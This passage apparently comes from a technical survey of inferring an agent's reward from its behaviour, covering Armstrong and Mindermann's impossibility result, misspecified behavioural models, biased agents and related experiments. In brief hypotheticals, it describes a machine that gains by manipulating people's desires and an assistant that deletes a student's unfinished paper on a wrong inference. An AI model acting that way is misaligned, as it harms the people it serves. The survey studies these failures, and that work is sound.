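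Langosco and colleagues also found that agents went for the coin more reliably if it had been somewhere else in even a small share of the training levels. Such levels may be rare in practice, so later researchers have looked for ways to focus training on them. The 2025 mouse and cheese experiments compared ordinary training with methods that favour mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that heads for the corner does worst in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods tend to pick out the mazes that distinguish the two goals. They made the wrong goal less common but didn't always eliminate it.

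## Separating what an agent wants from how well it plans

An experimenter who moves the walls of a maze learns about an agent's reward only by assuming that the agent still heads for what it values most. The theorems about several environments all depend on an assumption like this, which often fails for people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. Most of us would say the student underestimated the work. An observer who allows only for random mistakes can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

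Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer both an agent's reward and its mistakes from its behaviour alone, even if we prefer simpler explanations.

### Planners and decompositions

They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner. The planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy:

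$$p:\mathcal{R}\to\Pi.$$

The planner covers everything between what an agent wants and what it does, including foresight, biases, false beliefs and bad habits. One planner always acts optimally, while another takes whichever action gives the highest reward at the next step. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ produce the observed policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$, the pair $(p,R)$ is a decomposition of that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy. For simplicity, they consider only policies that assign one action to each state, and rewards that depend on the state and action and lie between −1 and 1.

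An observer could explain why a chess player usually loses by combining a reward for winning with a planner that overlooks threats, or a reward for losing with a planner that is good at losing. The observer can probably rule out the second explanation from the moves, because a skilled loser would give away the queen early and decline to capture an undefended rook. A player who wants to lose but is bad at it is much harder to rule out.

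### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann first prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner $p$ gives $p(R)=\pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. The chess player's moves are therefore consistent with wanting to win, to lose, or to arrange the pieces in pretty patterns. A noisy agent's policy left one unknown number per state when the behavioural model was known, but when the planner is unknown, the policy doesn't rule out any reward.

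This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. The regret of a policy is how much worse it does than the best policy, as measured by the true reward:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V_R^{*}-V_R^{\pi}.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines that see a corrupted version of their reward. For any policy $\pi$ that a helper might follow,

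$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

Whatever the helper does, the person might have a reward under which the helper loses at least half as much as anyone could lose.

We can see why by comparing a reward $R$ with its opposite, $-R$. Let $D$ be the largest possible loss under $R$, which is the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. The helper either loses at least $D/2$ under $R$ or gets a return more than $D/2$ above the worst policy's. In the second case, it loses more than $D/2$ under $-R$, because the worst policy under $R$ is the best under $-R$.

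Suppose a helper must press one of two buttons at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. One button gives the person 1 and the other gives −1, but the helper doesn't know which is which. Always pressing the right button is worth 10 and always pressing the wrong one is worth −10, so the largest possible loss, compared with always pressing the right one, is 20. A helper that picks at random each time earns 0 on average, so its average loss is 10 whichever button is right, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

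A reviewer for the 2018 NIPS conference, which published the paper, objected that this result was hardly new, since Everitt and colleagues had already proved it. The reviewer thought the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not help

Nobody seriously believes in a planner that ignores its reward, and scientists usually dismiss such contrived explanations with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. The most general formal version measures an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. An observer can then use a prior in which each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability.

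Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd decompositions that do well by this measure. They use a greedy planner $p_g$, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward $R_\pi$ that pays 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else. They also define the negative of a planner as the planner that does what the original would do with the opposite reward, so $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. The three decompositions are:

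- $(p_\pi,0)$, an agent that wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless;
- $(p_g,R_\pi)$, an agent that wants to do exactly what it does, and succeeds every time;
- $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$, an agent that hates everything it does, and always picks the action it likes least.

$R_\pi$ is the reward that makes even a bottle cap optimal. All three pairs reproduce the policy exactly, and all three are nearly as simple as any decomposition can be. To see this, start from any pair $(p,R)$ that fits. A short program can compute the policy from it by applying $p$ to $R$. Another short program can then build any of the absurd pairs from the policy. For the agent that wants nothing, this gives

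$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the two short programs. The inequality holds for every pair that fits, so no pair can be much simpler than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a pair people would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd pairs, because it has to imply how large each mistake is in every situation. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods because they had thought about the last digits of their social security numbers. An acceptable pair would have to account for the strength of this effect, and for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs imply either that the agent never makes a mistake or that it makes the same one at every step.

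The exactly opposite reward causes trouble even without this argument. If $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p,-R)$, because the two minus signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R).$$

On this reading, the chess player wants to lose but is bad at it, so they choose the same moves as a weak player who wants to win. The reading correctly predicts every move, including the capture of the rook, and the occasional victory. A machine that accepted it and helped the player would make them lose every game.

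The opposite pair takes almost no extra bits to describe. If the minus signs took even ten, the ordinary reading would be about 1,000 times more probable under the simplicity prior. But they may not take any, because a program that looks for the lowest-valued move is no longer than one that looks for the highest. In that case, the prior is no reason to think that the players want to win.

### What depends on the choice

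Physicists can also invent rival theories that no experiment could distinguish. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines invisible angels who push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change the angel theory's probability relative to Einstein's, but a physicist would make the same predictions with either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can likewise agree on everything the person will do, but a machine may act very differently depending on which one it uses.

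Different wants can fit the same behaviour, given a suitable account of the person's irrationality. In an example from a commenter on Armstrong's essay, a machine infers that somebody who drinks a lot of coffee would rather not, and drinks it only because of some limitation. Another machine might infer that the person wants heroin and has made a mistake by never trying it, because they would probably behave as if they wanted it once they had.

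The same ambiguity affects attempts to define manipulation. If an advertisement makes people buy something, it may have made them want it, or it may have got them to act against what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine could gain by manipulating people even if it assigned a very low probability to manipulation changing what they want. This is because it could choose which desires to create, and would do best with ones that were extremely easy to satisfy.

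### Why more environments do not remove the ambiguity

Amin and Singh's method of moving the walls assumes that the agent acts optimally in every maze. The observer can treat all the mazes as one large environment whose state includes the layout of the walls. The theorem applies to this environment too, so when the planner is unknown, the agent's behaviour across all the mazes still fits every reward. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour the same in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add this ambiguity as a third kind, alongside Amin and Singh's representational and experimental kinds.

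If the observer gave the chess player weaker opponents, the player would win more often, but so would somebody who was trying to lose and was bad at it. The observer could also offer $100 for each win and see whether the player tries harder, but this test assumes that the player wants money. Somebody who disliked money and was bad at avoiding it would behave in the same way.

In this example, an observer may need to add only two assumptions to settle the matter: that the player wants $100, which is hardly controversial, and that the player plans in much the same way with and without the prize. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, meaning that they concern what the agent wants or what counts as rational and can't be derived from observation alone. They compare their result to Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

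### How well the premises hold up

The complexity of an object depends on the programming language used to describe it. Any two languages agree up to a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the right decomposition, choosing the simplest decomposition gives the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign. This seems fair, since somebody who designs a language around the right answer must already know it. But the restriction leaves "briefly" undefined. The NIPS reviewer pointed out that the constant in the draft could be large, and that an enormous number of planner-reward pairs would then count among the simplest.

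The weakest premise is that the right decomposition is more complex than the absurd ones. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour works by applying a certain planner to a certain reward. The absurd pairs, which contain the policy, would then contain this program too, and the right pair would be about as simple as they are. The right pair does carry extra information about mistakes, but the shortest program for an output can contain information that is hard to extract from the output. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in effect that people have spent centuries looking for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and haven't found one. This is some evidence for the premise, which they rightly present as a conjecture. Even if the conjecture were false, the problem of the opposite reward would remain.

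Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs, but it still allows an observer to divide the states into two groups and use the planner that ignores rewards in one group and the greedy planner in the other.

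The theorem also restricts the observer to behaviour, but evidence about how the agent reaches its decisions can help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. She calls, so the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this situation.

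If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The observer would still have to establish that the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, which is harder for a brain or a neural network, where nothing has a label. With a human Alice, we would probably watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already make many assumptions about people.

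People's judgements of one another might supply the missing assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people had little trouble recognising and allowing for each other's mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Agreement between observers doesn't show that these assumptions are correct, because observers with the same wrong assumption would also agree.

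The agreement also has limits. American and Indian participants in one study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This suggests that shared assumptions are enough to interpret the chess player, whom almost everyone would read the same way, but not every choice a helpful machine would have to understand.

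### Learning the planner where the reward is known

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the planner from data if it had a little extra information. They simulated 12 agents in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. One agent was optimal and the other five basic types each had a bias:

- a myopic agent saw only nearby rewards;
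- two agents overvalued immediate rewards, and only one of them foresaw that it would be tempted;
- an overconfident agent underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and an underconfident agent overestimated it.

The remaining six were noisy versions of these. The planner was a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning. In one method, the researchers trained it on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In another, they had no known rewards, but first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. They measured how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred one, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how well each method predicted the agents' actions after the walls had moved:

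| Method | Reward earned, average over all 12 agents | Correct predictions, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| assume it is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| start from an optimal planner, then learn both | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| learn both with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point in practice. Without any assumption about how well the agents planned, the network predicted the optimal agent's actions better than any other method did, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Shah and colleagues point out that assuming an agent plans the same way in similar tasks isn't enough, because an agent that perfectly minimises the opposite reward also plans the same way every time.

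They were lukewarm about learning the planner, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. They also tried an exact planning algorithm that assumed a near-optimal agent. On the five biased agents without noise, it earned between 87.5% and 98.9%, while the planner learned from known rewards earned between 81.0% and 91.8%. But the exact algorithm earned less than 9% on two of the noisy agents, so noise hurt its performance more than bias did. The grids probably limited the harm from bias, because an observer who can identify the best square can earn most of the reward by going there and staying.

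Schwarzer and colleagues use no planner. They train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples of both, and it performs close to the maximum on the same benchmark. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal location. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. In other tests, the arm reached for a systematically wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the goal. The resulting policies were still nearly optimal as long as each wrong place corresponded to only one goal.

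An observer who has seen enough examples with known rewards can correctly interpret an agent that consistently does the opposite of what it should. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited examples their method does as well as the behaviour allows, if the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples. The standard dataset for the robot arm had 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the new policy might go, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit.

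In a simulator, the programmer knows the reward because they wrote it. With people, a researcher has to create known rewards, for instance by paying a chess player to win some games and lose others. The researcher could measure how well the player pursues each aim and use those measurements to interpret the unpaid games. This would probably settle whether the player normally wants to win, provided that the player wants the money and makes the same kinds of mistake when unpaid.

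### Assuming a particular kind of imperfection

Observers can also narrow the range of possible planners using what psychologists know about human error. Asked in advance, people typically prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but when the time comes some take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow. No agent with a constant discount factor would switch. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future especially steeply, explains both choices without any change in how much they like money. It can also explain detours, as in one of Shah and colleagues' grids, where an agent that foresees temptation takes a longer and more dangerous route to a large reward because the short route passes a smaller reward. An observer who didn't know about this bias might conclude that the agent disliked something on the short route.

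A known bias can even make behaviour more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person near a hole who can try for one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so moving away doesn't show which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger one.

But the observer has to pick the right bias. An observer who wrongly attributes the graduate student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting may infer that the student enjoys writing at night. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that makes this inference and deletes the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again. Skalse and Abate note that researchers generally try to reduce errors from a wrong behavioural model by adding more knowledge of human behaviour by hand.

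A compromise is to estimate the planner from the data, but only within a small family of planners. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models that play games about shared resources. Five numbers describe the planner: how reliably it picks the better action, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random. A model that contributes little to a common pot may not value the other player's payoff, or it may not be planning for later rounds. The method estimates the preferences and the five numbers together, so its preference estimates reflect uncertainty about the planner.

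Abels and colleagues collected choices in 500 scenarios for each game and repeated 100 of them ten times to help separate random variation from stable preferences. They also told the model how its partner would behave, so the observer didn't have to guess its beliefs about the partner. Their estimates predicted unseen choices better than estimates that assumed perfect planning. This supports the five-number planner as a description of behaviour, but it can't confirm every assumption behind the preferences. For example, the reliability number can't be negative, so the family excludes an agent that tends to pick what it values least. The researchers had to supply this sensible normative assumption themselves.

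Resource-rational models are meant to be less arbitrary. They assume that an agent plans as well as its limited time and brainpower allow, and they attribute its apparent mistakes to those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory explain many biases, perhaps as good solutions to problems that our ancestors faced. They object that it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The effort of thinking is also another unknown. A chess player who moves quickly may not care much about winning or may find thinking very tiring. If winning mattered twice as much and thinking were twice as tiring, the player would think for just as long.

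### The easy goal inference problem

In what Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, an observer has a complete table of a person's behaviour and must work out what the person wants. Any reasonable approximation would count as a solution, but he thinks the problem is still far from solved. Asking the person doesn't solve it, because their answers are already in the table and the observer still has to decide how far to believe them.

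Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports Christiano's view that better prediction can't identify a person's mistakes, because every reward can be paired with some model of planning that predicts all of the person's behaviour perfectly. Christiano also doubts that anyone could write the model of mistakes by hand, because he expects that to be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour.

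The experiments with known rewards offer a partial answer, because a machine can learn what counts as a mistake from labelled examples. People can provide these for reaching a square in a grid or winning a game of chess, but nobody has a collection of past city-design decisions labelled with what the residents wanted. Christiano suspects that cognitive science won't fill the gap either. He thinks it is much more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it. He also thinks the most plausible principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people would want a machine to pursue for them.

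## What happens when the assumed model of the agent is wrong

An agent's behaviour alone can't show how well it plans, so inferring its objective requires assuming a behavioural model. That model will be wrong to some extent, because people misjudge risks, give in to temptation and are often still learning what they like. Researchers call this mismatch between the assumed model and the agent's real behaviour misspecification. Some misspecification is unavoidable, so it matters how sensitive the inferred reward is to it.

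Skalse and Abate make this question exact. Let $f$ be the assumed model, which turns a reward into a policy, and let $g$ be the way the agent really turns its reward into a policy. An agent with reward $R^*$ then follows the policy $g(R^*)$, and the observer settles on some reward $R_H$ for which the model predicts the same behaviour:

$$f(R_H)=g(R^*).$$

The model is weakly robust to the error if $R_H$ always has the same best policies as $R^*$, and strongly robust if the two rewards always rank all policies in the same order. Strong robustness matters if a machine trained on $R_H$ falls short of the best policy. For both kinds, Skalse and Abate also require that the model could produce any behaviour the agent might show and would give the right answer if it were correct.

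If a model meets this last requirement, it tolerates an error exactly when the agent behaves as the model predicts it would under some reward equivalent to its true one. For example, an observer who assumes $\beta=1$ when it is 2 infers rewards twice the true ones, which rank all policies in the same order.

### What each standard model tolerates

Applying this rule to the three standard models gives the following conditions:

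| Assumed model | Right best policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | if the agent tries every action and takes its best actions most often | only if the error is in $\beta$ |
| maximum causal entropy | no simple description | only if the error is in $\alpha$ |
| optimal | no error tolerated | no error tolerated |

Suppose an agent in the two-state world has reward 1, which gives 1 for staying in B, but slips 10% of the time in either state, however much the slip reduces its return. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta=1$ will infer from the 9-to-1 odds that each mistake reduces the return by $\log 9\approx2.2$. The true reductions are 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B. One reward that fits the observer's estimate gives 2.2 for every choice that leads to B, whether the agent is entering B or staying there. The best policy under this reward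 is still to go to B and stay, so the observer gets the best policy right.

The rest of the ranking is unreliable. For example, one policy moves back and forth between A and B forever, while another moves from A to B only 5% of the time but stays in B once it arrives. Starting from A, they are worth 0 and 3.1 under the true reward but 11.6 and 7.6 under the inferred one, so the inferred reward ranks them in the wrong order.

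Even mistaking one standard model for another can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion. An agent that follows the entropy model values having options. With $\alpha=1$ and no discounting, it has a 55% chance of choosing a room where it can take one of two prizes worth 1 each over a room with a single prize worth 1.5. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that the room with two prizes is worth more, and so will get even the best policy wrong.

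The optimality model is the most fragile because it treats every action the agent ever takes as one of the best available. An agent that occasionally makes mistakes in every state will therefore seem indifferent between all its options. The list of actions that an optimal agent uses contains no more information than an observer needs to find the best policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent's action frequencies contain more than that, so some of the information can be wrong without doing harm.

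This verdict is partly due to how strict the definition is. Even the commuter who always takes the same one of two equally good routes violates the model. The observer wrongly infers that the other route is worse, but an assistant that acts on this inference will still choose a good route.

### Wrong discount factors and dynamics

The viewer in the earlier example can watch either three comedies worth 1 each or a series whose third episode is worth 4. At a discount factor of 0.5, the viewer picks the comedies. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that the third episode is worth at most $2.71/0.81\approx3.35$. If both that episode and a film worth 3.5 were available to watch immediately, an assistant using this estimate would put on the film, even though the viewer would prefer the episode.

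Assuming the wrong dynamics causes similar errors. A commuter may take a 30-minute route because the alternative, over a bridge, takes 20 minutes when the bridge is open but 50 on the half of days when it is closed. An observer who thinks the bridge is always open will infer that the commuter dislikes it, and will recommend the 30-minute route even on a day when everyone knows the bridge is open.

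Skalse and Abate prove that if shaping a reward doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts, the model isn't robust to a wrong discount factor, even in the weak sense, as long as actions affect what happens next. Similarly, if redistribution doesn't change the predicted behaviour, the model isn't robust to wrong dynamics. Both results apply to all three standard models. Using the correct discount factor afterwards doesn't help. The agent's behaviour fits a family of rewards that are interchangeable at its own discount factor, while the observer's model allows a family that are interchangeable at a different one. Whichever discount factor we later use with the inferred reward, at least one of these families contains rewards with different best policies.

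### A false preference for donuts

People who discount hyperbolically don't have a constant discount factor. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way. She discounts an outcome $d$ steps away by a factor of $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ measures how strongly she favours the present.

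Let $k=1$, and suppose that a donut is worth 5 to Alice and a meal at the café 12. The shop on her route is four steps from the start and the café is two steps further on. An identical shop in another direction is only three steps from the start. Her options are worth:

| | at the start | at the door of the shop on her route |
|---|---|---|
| nearer donut shop | $5/4=1.25$ | |
| donut shop on her route | $5/5=1$ | $5$ |
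| café | $12/7\approx1.71$ | $12/3=4$ |

Alice sets out for the café because it looks best from the start, but changes her mind at the door. She is "naive", meaning that she doesn't foresee this. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes would foresee it, and would take an eight-step detour that avoided both shops if there were one. The café would be worth $12/9\approx1.33$ by that route, which is still more than the nearer donut shop.

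Evans and colleagues consider a record of three trips on which an agent ended up at a donut shop twice and took a detour to the café once. Suppose an observer treats each trip as a single Boltzmann-rational choice between the two, with $\beta=1$. The best-fitting estimate is that donuts are worth $\log 2\approx0.69$ more than the café, even if the agent, like Alice, actually values the café 7 more. More data can strengthen this false preference. If the agent gave in to temptation on 99 trips out of 100, the estimate would rise to $\log 99\approx4.6$.

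This observer ignores the evidence in the route. An agent who had wanted a donut from the start would have gone to the nearer shop, and one who had simply wanted the café would have kept walking. Evans and colleagues' model jointly infers the agent's tastes, beliefs, noise and time discounting. Given the three trips, it puts the probability that the agent prefers the café at 0.59. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and attributes the detour to noise.

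Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge the same three trips, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is consistent with an even split. It is still some evidence that people don't simply count choices, since counting would favour donuts by two to one. But it doesn't show that the judges were right, and Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard than human judgement.

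The same walk can have other explanations. People who knew nothing else about Alice tended to suggest that she didn't know about the nearer shop, or that she preferred the one further away. People who had already seen her go to the café twice rated temptation highest. An observer who models temptation can therefore consider the right explanation, but may need further evidence to choose it.

### Biases the observer knows about

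Alice doesn't meet Skalse and Abate's condition, because her most frequent action at the door of the shop isn't the best one by her own undiscounted preferences. The Boltzmann model is therefore not guaranteed to infer those preferences correctly. An observer who knows about the bias can do much better. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight kinds of imperfect agent by changing one part of the equation that defines optimal values.

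They placed these agents in 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions. The observer knew exactly how the agent planned and that the true reward was one of 64 candidates. For seven of the eight kinds of agent, at some strength of the bias, 30 steps of behaviour were more informative about the reward than 30 steps from a perfectly rational agent. The exception was an agent that perceived gains and losses unevenly. Behaviour from optimistic agents was the most informative.

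In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane, and an observer had to infer which of four rewards it was pursuing. A car that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards. One that planned three or five steps ahead did the same unless its reward put enough weight on speed, in which case it drove off the road to overtake. The observer learned less about the reward when the car planned further ahead. Identifying the reward with certainty would have taken 1.39 nats of information. Watching the car provided 0.70 nats when it planned three steps ahead, 0.56 at five steps and only 0.004 at seven.

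The researchers then had the observer assume that every agent was Boltzmann-rational. This damaged the inferences far more than the differences between biases had. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. For instance, a myopic agent in a grid went to a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away for it to consider. The observer started out uncertain, but this behaviour made it confident in the false belief that the distant reward couldn't be much larger.

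The observer didn't need a perfect model to avoid this. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often got better results than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who confused two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. These results are encouraging, but each simulated agent had only one bias, and real people have several at once.

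### How small an error has to be

Skalse and Abate test whether an almost correct model of the agent always leads to an almost correct reward, using their distance between rewards, which runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, they remove the effects of shaping and redistribution from both rewards, rescale what is left to the same size, and measure how far apart the results are. If the distance is small, switching to a policy that one reward prefers can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the other reward. If the distance is large, some such switch loses a large share.

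A model provably withstands small deviations in behaviour if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce clearly different policies. No continuous model, meaning one in which slight changes in the reward cause only slight changes in behaviour, meets this condition. The Boltzmann and entropy models are both continuous, so they fail it.

The problem arises when agents are nearly indifferent. Suppose one agent in the two-state world gets a reward of 0.001 for staying in B and another gets −0.001, and both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$. Their rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but their choice probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point in either state, so a tiny deviation from the model can make one agent look like the other.

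Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve this, because shaping can make the rewards larger without strengthening the agent's preferences. The observer would have to know that, with the shaping removed, those preferences were neither very weak nor very strong. This seems a reasonable assumption about somebody who has gone to some trouble to get what they want, and it would make a small enough deviation harmless under either model.

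The results for discount factors and dynamics are more worrying. Any error in either, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 away from the true one. This is a worst case, and restricting the possible rewards can sometimes avoid it, as it can when a reward is reused in a new setting.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that small biases can, in the worst case, cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they prove that, under certain assumptions, this error is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the model tightens the bound. They tested these ideas on simulated and human demonstrations.

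Hong and her colleagues' main assumption is strong log-concavity, which means the fit to the data gets worse at a guaranteed rate in every direction away from the best-fitting reward, so a small change in the data can move the best fit only a little. Skalse and Abate object that Hong's group doesn't establish when this holds. They also object to the assumption that a single reward fits best, which shaping usually violates, and to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. By that measure, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost identical.

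The uniqueness objection is weaker when the observer has restricted the reward to a few known features. The distance objection seems more serious. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with $\beta=1$, the curvature that the guarantee relies on is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better option. This is about 1/4 when the options are almost equally good and about 1/22,000 when their rewards differ by 10. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the agent is nearly indifferent, which is also when a small numerical error can reverse the ranking.

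### Options the agent did not have

An observer can understand perfectly how an agent chooses and still be wrong about what it was choosing between. Suppose somebody takes the bus, and the observer wants to know whether they value comfort. Walking scores 0 for comfort, the bus 1 and a car 2. What the observer infers depends on the assumed options:

- If the options were walking and the bus, the person probably values comfort.
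- If they were the bus and a car, the person probably doesn't, and may even dislike it.
- If all three were available, the choice doesn't show whether the person likes or dislikes comfort.

To check the last case, let $w$ be the value of one point of comfort. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ takes the bus with probability

$$\frac{e^{w}}{1+e^{w}+e^{2w}}=\frac{1}{e^{-w}+1+e^{w}},$$

which is the same for $w$ and $-w$. So if the person doesn't own a car and the observer thinks they do, the observer will miss the evidence that they value comfort. If the observer also forgets that they could have walked, the inference will be the opposite of the truth.

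*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) classifies how the options a robot assumes a person had can differ from the person's real options. A robot watching a demonstration makes this kind of error whenever it assumes that the person could have moved in ways that were too difficult or had never occurred to them. The paper finds that some kinds of error are neither helpful nor harmful on average, while others are extremely harmful and can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what it should.

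### Limiting the size of mistakes without modelling them

An observer may know roughly how good a demonstrator is without knowing what kinds of mistake they make. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use only this knowledge. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far their policy $\pi_k$ falls short of the best. The method then keeps every reward $R$ that respects all the limits:

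$$\max_{\pi}J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for all }k,$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under $R$, scaled to an average per step. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, because otherwise the observer could satisfy any limit by shrinking them.

Suppose a student chooses between two buttons. The right one gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. The student presses the right one 80% of the time, losing 0.2 per press on average. If the observer assumes the average loss is at most 0.2, a reward function that favours the wrong button by $x$ fits the behaviour only if $0.8x\le0.2$, because the student would lose $x$ on 80% of presses. So $x$ can be at most 0.25. Adding a second student, who is right 95% of the time and has a limit of 0.05, lowers that maximum to about 0.05. Another demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible reward functions or leave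 it unchanged.

Kim and colleagues study how far the true best policy could fall short under any reward that remains. They prove that this shortfall is small if some demonstrator, or some mixture of demonstrators, is almost optimal and has a small limit. They also prove a second guarantee that needs no near-optimal demonstrator. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator would fall short by more than their limit if that reward were true. Finitely many demonstrators can be enough to meet this requirement.

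The more common approach is to estimate a noise level for each demonstrator and find the reward that makes their behaviour most likely. This tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes. Kim and colleagues construct cases where their own error bound can be made as small as they like, but the error of a maximum-entropy method of this kind stays at a fixed size, as does the error of a method that learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. Rankings also don't help when two demonstrators are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks. Experiments in a grid and in training a language model were consistent with the theory.

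The method assumes a limit on the size of people's mistakes instead of assuming what form they take, and that limit can be wrong too. If the observer sets a limit of 0.8 for the first student, it rules out no rewards. A limit of 0.1 rules out the true reward, because the student falls short by 0.2 under that reward. The reward that gives both buttons the same value is never ruled out, so the observer also needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. The limits have to come from outside the demonstrations, for example from the students' results on tasks where the teacher already knows the right answers.

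## Inferring the objective of an agent that is still learning

Most of the methods so far assume that a single rule, which may include a bias, links the agent's reward to its behaviour throughout the record. That rule changes while an agent is learning, so an action it takes in the first week may be much weaker evidence of its reward than the same action a year later. Any limit on how far the agent's behaviour falls short of optimal must also be revised as the agent improves.

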